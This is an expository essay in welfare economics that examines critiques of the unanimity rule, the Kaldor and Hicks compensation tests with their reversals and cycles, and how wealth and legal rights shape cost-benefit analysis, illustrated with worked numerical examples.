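Rae's criticism begins with what happens while people fail to agree. Buchanan and Tullock had given the example of a factory whose smoke damages nearby houses. They reasoned that if the smoke does more harm than it would cost to prevent, the residents can pay the owner to install equipment that removes it, and everyone will consent. If no such payment would satisfy everybody, even when negotiation is free, they held that the external cost is "only apparent and not real".

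Suppose A owns a factory whose smoke does 6 units of damage to B. A filter costs 4. If the law allows the smoke, B might pay A 5 units to install the filter, which leaves each one unit better off than before the deal. If the law instead entitles B to clean air, A buys the filter and B pays nothing. Both arrangements stop the smoke, but B is 5 units richer under the second. Now suppose the law allows the smoke and the filter costs 8. B won't offer more than 6, so no deal is possible. By Buchanan and Tullock's definition there is no real external cost, yet B still suffers 6 units of damage without having consented to it.

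Rae rejects Buchanan and Tullock's treatment of the factory in *The Calculus of Consent* as analytically incorrect, and refers readers to the political philosopher Brian Barry's criticism of the book in *Political Argument* (1965). Elsewhere in the book, Buchanan and Tullock say that a tax someone pays unwillingly is an external cost in the same sense as soot on their laundry. If the two are alike, a rule that lets B veto new taxes but not existing smoke protects B from only one of these costs.

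The general objection is that a voting rule can give everyone a veto over changes in policy but cannot, as a matter of logic, give everyone a veto over outcomes. At any moment the law either allows the smoke or forbids it, so if A will consent only to the first and B only to the second, one of them has to live under a policy they reject. Rae concludes that fully consensual government is unattainable. His most pointed example is a rule under which he keeps his twenty-seventh fur coat, and someone else's sick child goes unfed, unless he agrees to give up the coat.

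Changing what happens when people disagree only changes where the problem arises. Under the rule that Buchanan and Tullock discuss, existing policy continues, whereas under Wicksell's rule, spending stops. Rae finds a third version in John C. Calhoun, the South Carolina politician who wanted a veto that could undo existing laws as well as block new ones. If a law against smoke lapses whenever A objects to it, B is again left with the smoke.

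In a large population, each of these defaults is very likely to harm someone. Rae considers n citizens who each have an independent probability p of being harmed, so the chance that nobody is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a thousand citizens and a 1 per cent risk for each, that chance is about 1 in 23,000. Real risks are rarely independent, so the figure is only illustrative, but it applies equally to leaving a policy alone and to changing it.

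Others can also bribe people to use their vetoes. Rae cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that an ally who wanted a war to continue could use bribes to stop a government from making peace, which is easier when a few people can block a decision. But Rae grants that other voting rules share many of the faults he finds in unanimity. Majority voting harms people who didn't consent, and it can fail to adopt changes that everyone would prefer. His argument refutes the claim that unanimity alone would free everyone from harm imposed by others, but it gives no reason to choose majority voting.

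### The exchange with Samuels

Warren Samuels, an American economist who studied how law and markets affect each other, put a similar objection to Buchanan directly. The two men argued first in a law and economics journal and then in private letters, which they later published (Buchanan and Samuels 1975). Petach, in *Whose State and Whose Economy?*, traces the dispute to *Miller v. Schoene*, a 1928 US Supreme Court case.

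The case concerned a fungus that spends part of its life on red cedars, which it doesn't hurt, and part on apple trees, which it damages badly. In 1914 Virginia passed a law that let the state entomologist destroy cedars within two miles of an orchard without compensating their owners. The owners sued and lost. The Court reasoned that doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been "no less a choice". Samuels took this to mean that government could not avoid favouring one group. Neither cutting the cedars nor leaving them had the consent of both the cedar owners and the apple growers.

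Buchanan replied that apple growers might have paid cedar owners to cut down the trees. If there were too many growers to negotiate, he argued, the state could have arranged the payment, and the law failed the test of unanimity because the cedar owners were not compensated. He added that both groups might be thought to have agreed in advance to accept the legislature's majority decisions. In that case, the Court should have checked only whether the legislature had followed the constitution.

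Compensation would have made agreement possible, but only once someone had decided who should compensate whom. Buchanan's proposal assumes that cedar owners were entitled to keep trees that spread the fungus. If apple growers were entitled to healthy orchards, the cedar owners would have had to pay them for permission to keep the trees. Unanimity gives a result only after the law has settled these entitlements, and the parties would never agree on them themselves.

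In the letters, Samuels charged that requiring unanimity puts "too much power in the hands of the already privileged", because they can withhold consent. He also noted that markets constantly harm people without their consent, as when a new factory drives an old one out of business. If such losses are acceptable, he saw no reason to protect the status quo from losses caused by legislation. He did not accept that a smaller government means less coercion, since someone else's power grows as the government's shrinks. If Howard Hughes were the country's only capitalist, he wrote, Americans would be "just as socialized" as under a traditional socialist regime.

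*The Limits of Liberty* contains an answer to the point about markets. Buchanan's constitutional status quo is a set of rules, and people's holdings can rise and fall as long as the changes follow those rules. But if the existing rules allow a majority to levy taxes, a tax that moves the society from (90, 10) to (60, 60) also follows them. Deferring to the constitutional status quo then gives A no grounds to object to the tax, and A needs a further argument to show that the 90 units themselves are off limits.

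Buchanan denied holding the normative position that Samuels attributed to him, and said that he couldn't get from Samuels's analysis to "a viable future social order". His more substantial worry, in a 1972 article, was that nobody has any incentive to negotiate mutually beneficial trades if the state keeps redefining property rights. This is a good reason to want stable rights, but it applies equally to stable rights at (50, 50). It also counts against repeated redistribution more than against a single change, although people might reasonably doubt that a government that had redefined property rights once would stop there.

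### What follows from starting here

Buchanan's slogan is true as a claim about feasibility, but it excludes very little, since a majority that taxes A at (90, 10) also starts from here. Its practical point is that reforms made without the holders' agreement tend to meet resistance, which can make them difficult or impossible. How much resistance to expect is an empirical question, and the answer varies from case to case. Buchanan's own account of revolution shows that refusing to reform can be just as hard to sustain.

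Buchanan's defence is stronger as a constraint on method. Economists do not acquire authority over A and B by writing down a welfare function, and it is sensible to look for versions of a reform that everyone would accept, particularly since people know things about their own interests that an adviser doesn't. But the state's authority to impose is also in question when it protects A's 90 units from B, who never agreed to that either. Buchanan answers that the state can enforce only existing rights, since no others exist. This explains why courts enforce A's current title, but it doesn't show that a legislature should leave that title unchanged.

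"We start from here" does not by itself establish that A may veto any loss. A moral title to present holdings would close this gap, but Buchanan says he does not intend to provide one. Yet he says that the status quo must be evaluated "as if it were legitimate", whatever its history, and that correcting it by force would be a further violation of the social contract. Someone who believes that A's family stole the land has no reason to accept the first claim, and without it the second is much weaker. Wicksell stated openly that his rule presupposed a just distribution of property. Buchanan needs the same premise or a substitute for it.

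## The Kaldor and Hicks tests, and why they can reverse

Under a unanimity rule, the winners from a reform have to compensate the losers before it can go ahead. The compensation tests of Kaldor and Hicks require only that compensation be possible, not that anyone pay it. If a reform moves A and B from (90, 10) to (60, 60), B could give A 30 units and still have 30, up from 10. The reform passes even if B pays A nothing.

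### What each test requires

Kaldor proposed his test in a short note of 1939, and Encyclopedia.com's *Welfare Economics* dates the "New Welfare Economics" from that note. He was answering Harrod's point that economists could not applaud the repeal of the Corn Laws without weighing the landlords' losses against the gains of people who bought bread. Kaldor argued that nobody had to make that comparison. In a passage quoted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he wrote that an economist need only show that if all the losers received full compensation, "the rest of the community will still be better off than before". He thought it was a political question whether the landlords should actually be compensated.

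Hicks adopted the idea the same year. He had first defined a "permitted reorganisation" as one that harmed nobody, but almost any reform in a market economy changes prices, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. He therefore widened the term to include any reform whose winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

Let x be the state before a change and y the state after it.

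- **Kaldor's test:** the change passes if some redistribution of the goods available in y would be a Pareto improvement on x.
- **Hicks's test:** the change passes if no redistribution of the goods available in x would be a Pareto improvement on y.

A reform passes Hicks's test if the losers couldn't profitably bribe the winners to forgo it. The test isn't in his 1939 article, and Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012), in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*, credit it to an article he published a year later. In the example, B would want at least 60 units to forgo the reform. Without the reform there are only 100 units, so A would keep at most 40 after bribing B, less than the 60 A gets if the reform goes ahead. A therefore can't profitably bribe B, and the reform passes.

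Applied economists usually express both tests in money. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a loss, and *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least they would take to give up a benefit or bear a loss. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners' WTP for it exceeds the losers' WTA. It passes Hicks's test if the winners' WTA to go without it exceeds the losers' WTP to stop it. These amounts depend partly on how rich each person is.

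Lozada (2021) proves in a draft paper that a move from x to y passes Hicks's test exactly when the move back from y to x fails Kaldor's. When there is only one good, any increase in the total passes both tests and any decrease fails both, however the good is distributed. For example, if A has 90 units and B has 10, a move that leaves A with nothing and B with 120 passes both tests.

The Kaldor and Hicks tests disagree about pure transfers. A move from (90, 10) to (50, 50) fails Kaldor's test, because no division of 100 units is a Pareto improvement on (90, 10). It passes Hicks's test, because no division of 100 units is a Pareto improvement on (50, 50) either. The move back to (90, 10) also passes Hicks's test, so a society that used this test alone could go back and forth forever.

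### A reversal with two goods

Kaldor's test has a similar problem once there are two goods. Suppose that A and B both like bread and wine, and that each person's welfare is

u = √bread + √wine.

The square roots mean that an extra unit of either good is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it, so both people prefer a mixture. A policy would move them from state X to state Y.

| | A's bread | A's wine | A's welfare | B's bread | B's wine | B's welfare |
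|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| State Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

The policy hurts A and helps B. To apply Kaldor's test, we take the goods available in Y, one loaf and two bottles, and look for a way to divide them that makes at least one person better off than in X and no one worse off. If B gives A a bottle, A has one loaf and one bottle, with a welfare of 2, and B has one bottle, with a welfare of 1. A is better off than in X and B is no worse off, so the move to Y passes. If B gives only half a bottle, both are better off than in X, with a welfare of 1.71 for A and 1.22 for B.

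Now suppose that the society has moved to Y without B compensating A, and someone proposes going back. The goods available in X are two loaves and one bottle. If A gives B a loaf, A has one loaf, for a welfare of 1, and B has one loaf and one bottle, for a welfare of 2. B is better off than in Y and A is no worse off, so both the policy and its repeal pass Kaldor's test.

Both moves fail Hicks's test. Before the policy, A can offer B half a loaf to forgo it. A then has one and a half loaves, for a welfare of 1.22, and B has half a loaf and a bottle, for 1.71. Both prefer this to Y, so the bribe is profitable. Once they are in Y, B can likewise offer A half a bottle to stay, and both prefer the result to X.

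The legal philosopher Coleman used the same four bundles in 1980, with slightly different assumptions about preferences, to argue that Kaldor and Hicks's approach is a poor basis for decisions. Tibor Scitovsky had discovered the problem in 1941, and economists call such cases *Scitovsky reversals*.

### Why the answer depends on where one starts

Kaldor's test compares the old goods as people actually hold them with the new goods divided in any way. Keenan and Snow, whom Lozada quotes, make the general point that the test compares one allocation with a whole set of allocations. In X, A has all the bread and B has all the wine, which is a poor arrangement for two people who like both. A good division of Y's goods beats this, so Kaldor's test favours moving to Y. Hicks's test holds the new distribution fixed and lets people rearrange the old goods. Y's actual division is as poor as X's, so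 a good division of X's goods beats it, and Hicks's test favours staying at X.

The bias disappears if we rearrange both collections of goods. A collection's *utility frontier* shows the highest welfare that B can have for each level of A's welfare. Since A and B have the same tastes here, an efficient division gives A some fraction s of the bread and the same fraction of the wine. With X's goods, A's welfare is then √s(√2 + 1) and B's is √(1 − s)(√2 + 1), so on the frontier

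u_A² + u_B² = (√2 + 1)² ≈ 5.83.

Y's goods give the same equation, so the two collections offer identical opportunities. In the actual states X and Y, the squares add up to only 3. Each test holds one distribution fixed, and the waste in that distribution counts in favour of the other collection.

Reversals can occur even when people have made all the obvious trades. In Scitovsky's original example, both states were efficient given the goods available in them. Such reversals can happen when tastes differ. Suppose that A values a loaf as much as two bottles and B values a bottle as much as two loaves, so that A's welfare is 2 × bread + wine and B's is bread + 2 × wine.

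Suppose the first state has two loaves and one bottle. A has half a loaf and B has everything else, so A's welfare is 1 and B's is 3.5. The second state has one loaf and two bottles. B has half a bottle and A has everything else, so A's welfare is 3.5 and B's is 1. In neither state is there a trade that would benefit both. Yet redistributing the second state's goods so that A gets the loaf and B gets both bottles would give A 2 and B 4, making both better off than in the first state. Redistributing the first state's goods so that A gets both loaves and B gets the bottle would give A 4 and B 2, making both better off than in the second state.

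The reversal arises because each person is rich when the good they care less about is plentiful. Waldman (2014), in *Welfare economics: the perils of Potential Pareto*, gives the example of rezoning cornfields as vineyards, which enriches a winemaker who prefers bourbon at the expense of a distiller who prefers wine. The cornfields are more valuable if the winemaker will do most of the drinking, but the vineyards are more valuable if the distiller will. The ranking of the two uses of the land therefore depends on how the output is shared.

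### Scitovsky's double test

Scitovsky called the reversal absurd and proposed that a change must pass both tests. It must be possible to redistribute the new goods so that everyone is better off than before the change, and impossible to redistribute the old goods so that everyone is better off than after it. The results for the examples so far are as follows.

| Change | Kaldor | Hicks | Double test |
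|---|---|---|---|
| X to Y | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Y to X | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| (90, 10) to (50, 50) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| (50, 50) to (90, 10) | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| (90, 10) to (60, 60) | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The double test removes the contradiction by not ranking X and Y, so a society that makes only changes that pass stays in whichever of the two it began in. Like the Pareto criterion, the test favours the status quo once it is combined with a rule to stay put. But it protects A's holdings much less than the no-loser rule does, since a move from (90, 10) to (0, 120) still passes.

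The double test can even block a Pareto improvement. Lozada shows that a change which reduces the quantities of goods always fails Hicks's test, even if it makes everyone better off. In an example with the same square-root utilities, A has 2.2 loaves and no wine, while B has 2.2 bottles and no bread, so each has a welfare of 1.48. They open a market that uses up 0.2 of each good and trade until each has one loaf and one bottle, which raises each person's welfare to 2. The market fails Hicks's test because an even division of the original goods would have given each of them 2.10. Closing the market would pass Kaldor's test, although it would hurt both. The tests go wrong here because they assume that goods can be redistributed without loss. If that were true, the market would not have been worth opening.

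Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, found another defect, which is that a sequence of changes can pass the double test at every step and end where it started. Suppose a society chooses among three policies, each allowing only two distributions. The numbers give the welfare of A and B, and only their order matters.

| Policy | What would actually happen | What redistribution could achieve |
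|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 5) | (6, 2) |
| Q | (3, 3) | (2, 6) |
| R | (5, 1) | (4, 4) |

A society at P considers Q. Under Q, redistribution could achieve (2, 6), which beats (1, 5), and nothing available under P beats (3, 3), so the change passes both parts of the test. At Q, the society considers R, which passes because (4, 4) beats (3, 3) and neither distribution under Q beats (5, 1). At R, it considers P, which passes because (6, 2) beats (5, 1) and neither distribution under R beats (1, 5). After three approved changes, the society is back at P. The test would not approve reversing any single step, so checking each step for reversals would not reveal the cycle.

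Kenneth Arrow had already observed, in a note for the RAND Corporation, that the compensation principle doesn't give a true ordering of social decisions. He wrote the note to show how general this difficulty is, and Waldman identifies it as the first draft of Arrow's impossibility theorem.

### Samuelson's comparison of whole frontiers

Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that Scitovsky should have compared everything that was possible in each situation. By Samuelson's criterion, one collection of goods is better than another only if its whole utility frontier lies outside the other's, so that it allows B a higher level of welfare at every level of welfare for A.

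In the square-root example, X's and Y's goods have the same frontier, so neither collection is better. A collection of one and a half loaves and one and a half bottles is better than both, because its frontier, u_A² + u_B² = 6, lies outside theirs. The criterion also avoids Gorman's cycles, because if R's frontier lies outside Q's and Q's lies outside P's, then R's lies outside P's.

The example with different tastes shows that the double test can pass or fail the same change in goods depending on who ends up with what. A and B start with two loaves and one bottle, divided so that A's welfare is 1 and B's is 3.5. A change to one loaf and two bottles fails the test if A ends up with almost everything. It passes if A gets a quarter of the loaf and B gets the rest, which gives them 0.5 and 4.75, because no division of the original goods would be better for both. Someone loses in either case.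 The frontiers of the two collections cross, so neither offers better opportunities overall, and Samuelson's criterion does not rank them.

This result is more accurate but less useful to someone advising a government, because frontiers may often cross if policies usually mean more of one thing and less of another. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law also reports Samuelson's finding that a rise in the value of national consumption, measured at the new prices, doesn't show that the frontier has moved outwards, so economists can't settle the question with national income statistics. Even a frontier that lies wholly outside the old one shows only what redistribution could achieve, which is no reason to stop at (0, 120).

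### Boadway's paradox

To assess real policies, economists usually estimate each person's *compensating variation* instead of drawing utility frontiers. This is the most a winner would pay for the change, or the least a loser would accept to put up with it, counted as a negative amount. They add these amounts and approve the change if the total is positive. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that the total can be positive for changes that fail even Kaldor's test.

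Suppose A and B share a fixed supply of 30 loaves of bread and 30 bottles of wine. A always spends two thirds of any income on bread, and B spends two thirds on wine. A government moves money from B to A, raising A's share of total income from one fifth to four fifths. Because A spends a larger share of income on bread than B does, demand for bread rises, and the price of a loaf goes from two thirds of a bottle to one and a half bottles.

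A would give as many as 42.8 bottles for the new situation, and B would need 37.4 bottles to accept it, so the total is +5.4. If the government then reverses the transfer, A loses the equivalent of 24.9 bottles and B gains 28.6, for a total of +3.6. The transfer and its reversal both appear to create wealth, even though there are always 30 loaves and 30 bottles and both outcomes are efficient.

This happens because, at the new prices, either person could regain their old welfare by buying their old bundle of goods, or often more cheaply by buying less of whatever has become relatively expensive. Restoring both people's old welfare therefore costs at most as much as the old bundles, and usually less. Together, the old bundles contain the same goods as the new ones, so their cost equals the total new income. Subtracting the cost of restoring everyone's old welfare from that income leaves zero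 or, more often, a positive sum. When the sum is positive, A appears able to compensate B and have something left, but if A tried, the payment would itself change prices and the apparent gain would disappear.

The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law draws on Blackorby and Donaldson (1990) to conclude that in moves between efficient states this inconsistency is "the rule, not the exception". The sum works properly if there is only one good, if relative prices stay the same, or if everyone has the same tastes and buys goods in the same proportions at every income. Cost-benefit studies normally assume that relative prices stay the same, which is reasonable for a footbridge but not for a change that moves a large share of a country's income.

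Even in a simple sale, the choice of unit can change which part of the exchange counts as creating value. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, gives the example of Mary selling John an apple for 75 cents. Mary values the apple at 50 cents and John values it at a dollar. Measured in money, moving the apple creates 50 cents of value and the payment only redistributes. Measured in apples, the 75 cents is worth one and a half apples to Mary and three quarters of an apple to John, so the payment creates the value and moving the apple only redistributes. An economist who wants to recommend the "efficient" half of the exchange and leave the other half to politics has to choose a unit first.

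### Do reversals matter in practice?

Many economists accept all this in theory but still add up costs and benefits. Schmitz and Zerbe defended this practice in 2008, arguing that reversals are unlikely in most practical work, and developed the defence with Just in 2012. Just and colleagues claim that reversals aren't a fault of the compensation test, because the conditions for a reversal rarely hold, though they don't claim that the test is faultless. They discuss several such conditions, which vary a good deal in strength.

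One defence is that the reversal arises because nobody pays the compensation. If B gives A a bottle after the move from X to Y, they reach welfare levels of 2 and 1. The society can't then return to X, because that would harm A. It might still go back to producing two loaves and one bottle, since giving A 1.4 loaves and 0.7 bottles and B the rest would raise their welfare to 2.02 and 1.32. But if compensation is again paid so that nobody loses, both gain further. Actual Pareto improvements never lead back to an earlier distribution. The defence is sound, but it applies to a different rule from Kaldor's, which doesn't require payment.

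Just and colleagues also point out that moving goods between people is costly, and that a high enough cost prevents a reversal, though how high varies from case to case. In the square-root example, A needs only about 0.17 of a bottle to be as well off in Y as in X, while B can spare a whole bottle. The move to Y would therefore fail Kaldor's test only if more than four fifths of the payment were lost in transfer. The same proportion of the bread would have to be lost for the move back to X to fail.

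Reversals also cannot occur if one of the two states is *first-best*, meaning Pareto efficient when production can change as well as distribution. If Y is first-best, no division of X's goods can be a Pareto improvement on it, so the move from Y back to X fails Kaldor's test. For the same reason, the test can't rank two first-best states, as Just and colleagues acknowledge. They think this isn't serious, because no objective criterion can rank distributions of income. But real policies start and end in economies with monopolies, distorting taxes and uncorrected pollution. Just and colleagues accept that reversals remain relevant where government can't correct such failures, and few ministries that propose a road or a tariff can correct them all.

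Their most ambitious claim is that if a society can produce the same range of goods before and after the change, a reversal requires an *inferior* good, one that people buy less of as their incomes rise. Their proof measures every payment in a single good. A move from X to Y passes Kaldor's test if people's WTP for it, with losses counted as negative, adds up to more than zero. The move back to X passes only if their WTA to forgo the move to Y adds up to less than zero. But for a normal good, which people buy more of as they get richer, nobody's WTA is below their WTP, so the two conditions can't both hold.

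The square-root example is a counterexample to the general claim. At any fixed prices, A and B would buy more of both goods if their incomes rose, so neither good is inferior. A society that can turn one loaf into one bottle can produce both collections. The reversal still occurs because B compensates A with wine in the move to Y, and A compensates B with bread in the move back to X. If all compensation had to be in wine, the move back would fail the test, since A has no wine in X to give. The proof therefore covers only compensation in one fixed good, whereas the original tests allow any redistribution. Just and colleagues regard the goods in Coleman's example as inferior because a person who has received some cotton values further cotton less. By their own definition, this doesn't make a good inferior, and it is true of most goods people enjoy.

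Their argument about technology is more convincing. If a change lets a society produce at least as much of everything as before, its new production frontier never falls below the old one. If the economy also uses the new technology efficiently, no rearrangement of the old goods can improve on the result, so the test won't reverse. The same is true of free trade under textbook assumptions. In Waldman's example, a country that had 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth can open its borders and consume 60 bottles and 50 bolts. To the extent that repealing the Corn Laws enlarged what Britain could consume in this way, the test won't reverse in Kaldor's own case either, despite the landlords' losses.

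Many other policies, such as rezoning farmland, protecting a forest or limiting factory smoke, also give a society more of one thing and less of another. Just and colleagues reply that governments can usually adjust the scale of a policy, so the two alternatives are points on a single frontier of all feasible policies, and an efficient choice on that frontier doesn't reverse. This works if the government considers the whole range at once, but an official who has to approve or reject one rezoning plan is still comparing two points.

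Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, proposed a safeguard for such cases: check whether compensation would still be possible in an imaginary economy with a smaller capacity to produce. A change that passes this stricter test is less likely to reverse, but the reduction in capacity may need to be large. In the square-root example, both collections would have to shrink by almost half before the moves between X and Y stopped passing.

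Nobody in this exchange counts how often reversals occur in actual policy appraisals. Waldman argues that they become more likely as the number of people and goods grows, while Just and colleagues argue that most of the relevant policies are not subject to them. For a small project that barely changes prices or incomes, a reversal is probably not a concern. The danger is greatest when a policy changes both the mix of goods and who is rich enough to buy them, because the value of the new mix then depends on a distribution that the policy creates.

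## How prior wealth and legal rights enter cost-benefit analysis

Governments generally apply compensation tests through *cost-benefit analysis*. Their analysts add up money values, usually each person's willingness to pay (WTP) or willingness to accept (WTA), rather than work out how every good could be redivided. If a policy gives A 3 units of money and takes 2 from B, the values are 3 and −2. If it exposes B to noise or smoke, analysts have to estimate what B would pay to avoid it or accept to put up with it, and both amounts depend on what B already owns.

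### The same harm at different levels of wealth

Suppose a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of their wealth, w, minus a number b, which measures how bad a harm is, if they suffer that harm, such as living beside a waste dump. Giving rich and poor people the same b is an interpersonal comparison of welfare, but we couldn't speak of "the same harm" without one.

A person's WTP to escape the harm is the payment P that would leave them exactly as well off as if they had suffered it:

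ln(w − P) = ln w − b, so P = w(1 − e⁻ᵇ).

Their WTA is the compensation C that would leave them exactly as well off with the harm as they were without it:

ln(w + C) − b = ln w, so C = w(eᵇ − 1).

Both amounts are proportional to w, so the same harm counts ten times as much if it happens to someone ten times as rich. Adding up willingness to pay is the same as multiplying each harm by the victim's wealth and then adding up the results.

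Suppose that A has 90 units and B has 10, and that a town must put a dump beside one of their houses. With b = 0.1, A would pay up to 8.6 units to avoid it and B would pay up to 0.95. Even if the site beside B costs 5 units more to prepare, the analysis recommends that site, because its total cost is 5.95 units, compared with 8.6 for the site beside A. If the sites cost the same to prepare and eight people as poor as B lived beside the second one, they would together pay up to 7.6 units, and the analysis would still put the dump beside them.

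The exact proportion comes from the logarithm, but WTP rises with wealth for any normal good, as Glick and Lozada (2021) point out in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*. The exceptions are goods like cat food that people buy to eat themselves, an example they take from the legal scholar Edwin Baker. Lozada (2022), in *Non-monetary Valuation and the Perils of Potential Pareto*, prefers the phrase "willingness and ability to pay". Poor residents of "Cancer Alley", a polluted stretch of Louisiana, might offer very little for cleaner air because they lack money, and he thinks the usual phrase makes them look indifferent to pollution.

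Using money as the unit also favours the people who value money least, an observation Lozada cites from Kjell Arne Brekke. If A and B valued an hour of leisure equally and made their offers in hours instead of money, they would offer the same amount to avoid the dump. Adding up money values also makes the comparison between people that Kaldor and Hicks had hoped to avoid. The welfare economists Peter Hammond and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Glick and Lozada quote, complain that it gives equal value to a dollar a rich man spends on slightly better wine and a dollar a poor woman needs for her child's medicine.

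### The factory and the resident

Legal rights enter cost-benefit analysis through the difference between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA). Suppose a resident with 100 units of wealth lives beside a factory whose smoke does harm of b = 1. The resident would pay at most 63 units to stop the smoke but would want at least 172 to accept it. Polluting is worth 100 units to the factory, so it passes the cost-benefit test if the factory has the right to pollute and fails if the resident has the right to clean air.

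If the factory has a legal right to pollute, Kaldor's test applies to a ban. The resident would pay up to 63 for the ban, which is less than the 100 the factory would need in compensation, so the ban fails and the smoke continues. If the resident has a right to clean air, the test applies to permission to pollute instead. The factory would pay up to 100 for permission, which is less than the 172 the resident would need, so permission fails and the air stays clean. The outcome depends on who holds the right, even though the smoke, the profit and the resident's tastes are the same in both cases.

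Kaldor's test therefore keeps whichever rule is already in force, as long as the factory's gain lies between 63 and 172. The width of this range depends on the size of the harm. Within the same range, Hicks's test would overturn either rule, so after a change it would support changing back.

| Harm, b | WTP as a share of wealth | WTA as a share of wealth | WTA divided by WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.01 |
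| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.11 |
| 1 | 63% | 172% | 2.72 |
| 3 | 95% | 1,909% | 20.1 |

The resident can't offer more than they own, so WTP never exceeds wealth, while WTA has no upper limit. In this model, the two are almost equal for a very small harm, so it hardly matters who holds the right. Wealth still matters, because a person with ten times the wealth would pay ten times as much to avoid the same harm, however small.

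### Coase and wealth effects

In the factory example, the amount of pollution depends on who holds the right. The resident can't offer enough to stop the smoke if the factory holds it, and the factory can't offer enough to start if the resident does. Both results are efficient because neither leaves a deal that would benefit both parties. The example contradicts a stronger claim often made from Coase's argument, that without transaction costs the parties will bargain to the same amount of pollution whoever holds the right.

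The stronger claim requires no *wealth effects*, meaning that how much people value clean air does not change when they become richer or poorer. If the resident valued clean air at 80 units whatever they owned, WTP and WTA would both be 80, and the factory would pollute under either rule.

Wealth effects also change the outcome when the factory can vary its output. Let q be the fraction of full output the factory produces, with a profit of 200q − 100q², so that full output earns 100. The resident starts with 100 units of wealth and has welfare ln m − q, where m is the resident's money after any payment. Bargaining stops when the profit from a little more output equals the payment the resident would want for tolerating it, which gives 200(1 − q) = m.

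Suppose the resident captures all the gains from bargaining. If the factory holds the right, the resident pays it to cut output to 59 per cent. If the resident holds the right, the factory pays to raise output from zero to 27 per cent. If the resident instead valued the harm from full pollution at a fixed 100 units, both negotiations would end at 50 per cent.

Glick and Lozada describe the same mechanism with supply and demand curves. As the victims of pollution pay for cleaner air, they have less money left, so their demand for it falls. The economist E. J. Mishan made a similar argument in 1971. Glick and Lozada conclude that the Coase theorem fails even under the idealised assumptions of textbook economics. Their argument refutes the claim that the result is independent of rights, but it doesn't show that bargaining would end in an inefficient state, because 59 per cent and 27 per cent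 are each efficient for their own distribution.

### How large the gap is in experiments

Economists have measured WTP and WTA for the same thing in many surveys and experiments, and WTA is usually much higher. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that WTA averaged about seven times WTP. In 2014 Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt analysed 76 studies and put the ratio at about 3.3. They used a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large ratios, so the two figures don't show that the gap has shrunk. In both reviews the gap was wider for environmental goods than for ordinary purchases.

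Wealth effects explain very little of this gap. In the logarithmic model, someone with 20,000 units of wealth who would pay 5 units for a mug would want about 5.001 units to give it up. For WTA to reach seven times WTP, the person would have to be willing to pay about 86 per cent of their wealth for the good.

Another explanation is that some goods have no close substitutes. A person who loses a mug can buy another with the compensation, but no sum of money replaces a river or one's eyesight. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap can be very large in such cases even if people are perfectly rational. Lozada finds, without using prices, that the gap tends to grow with the size of the change and with how quickly one good becomes a poor replacement for the other. This explanation fits the high ratios for environmental goods, but experimenters also find a gap for mugs, which have plenty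 of substitutes.

Psychologists and behavioural economists attribute much of the remaining gap to *loss aversion*, a tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Someone who has just received a mug treats selling it as a loss. Experience seems to weaken the effect. In 2004 John List reported that experienced traders were much more willing than ordinary consumers to swap a mug for a chocolate bar, or a chocolate bar for a mug.

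How an analyst should treat a high WTA depends on which of these explanations applies. If a river has no substitute, the resident's high WTA correctly measures how much its loss would harm them. If the high WTA results from a reluctance to trade that people would later regret, the analyst has some reason to discount it. But people may really suffer more from a loss than they would enjoy an equal gain, and then the loss is worse for them whatever the psychological cause.

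Analysts often use willingness to pay for losses as well as gains because it is easier to measure. If they value the resident's loss of clean air at 63 rather than 172, they assume that the resident has no right to clean air and would have to buy it.

### Uncompensated losses

Suppose that B, with 10 units of wealth, owns a violin that adds 1 to B's welfare. A, with 90 units, would enjoy it half as much. B would want 17 units for the violin, and A would pay up to 35. If A takes it without paying, the change passes Kaldor's test, because A *could* have compensated B. If A owned the violin, A would want 58 units for it and B could offer only 6, so B taking it from A would fail the test, even though B would enjoy the violin twice as much.

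Lozada writes in his 2021 draft that, apart from its effect on incentives, a theft passes the test if the thief is rich enough to have paid the victim's price and fails if the thief is too poor. Incentives matter because people who expect theft spend money on locks and stop buying violins, and a proper analysis would count those costs. But legislatures and courts also make changes that resemble A's taking the violin, such as allowing an airport to direct its flights over a poor district.

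The no-loser rule preserves existing holdings by forbidding both thefts. Cost-benefit analysis protects neither owner from an uncompensated loss. It can approve a reform from (90, 10) to (60, 60), but it can also approve moving goods from B to A. Existing holdings still matter in cost-benefit analysis because they determine how much each person's gains and losses count.

Defenders often reply that losses will even out over many decisions, so everyone will gain from consistent use of the test. This is plausible when gains and losses are in money and fall at random, but it fails for the dump, because if the town needs a hundred dumps and chooses between A and B each time by adding up WTP, B gets all hundred. Glick and Lozada cite the same objection from the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson, and add Baker's point that a rich person who wins one case becomes richer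 and so more likely to win the next.

### The dispute in law and economics

Richard Posner, a judge and the best-known advocate of economic analysis of law, proposed that courts should assign rights so as to maximise wealth. By wealth he meant the total money value of everything, measured by what people would pay for it or accept to give it up. In a 1975 critique, Baker took up Posner's example of a barrel of water and two men dying in a desert. If the barrel goes to whoever would pay more, the richer man gets it. But if a court first gives it to the poorer man, he won't sell it at any price, so by the same measure he now values it more. Baker concluded that the wealth-maximising award depends on an initial distribution, which is what the two men are disputing.

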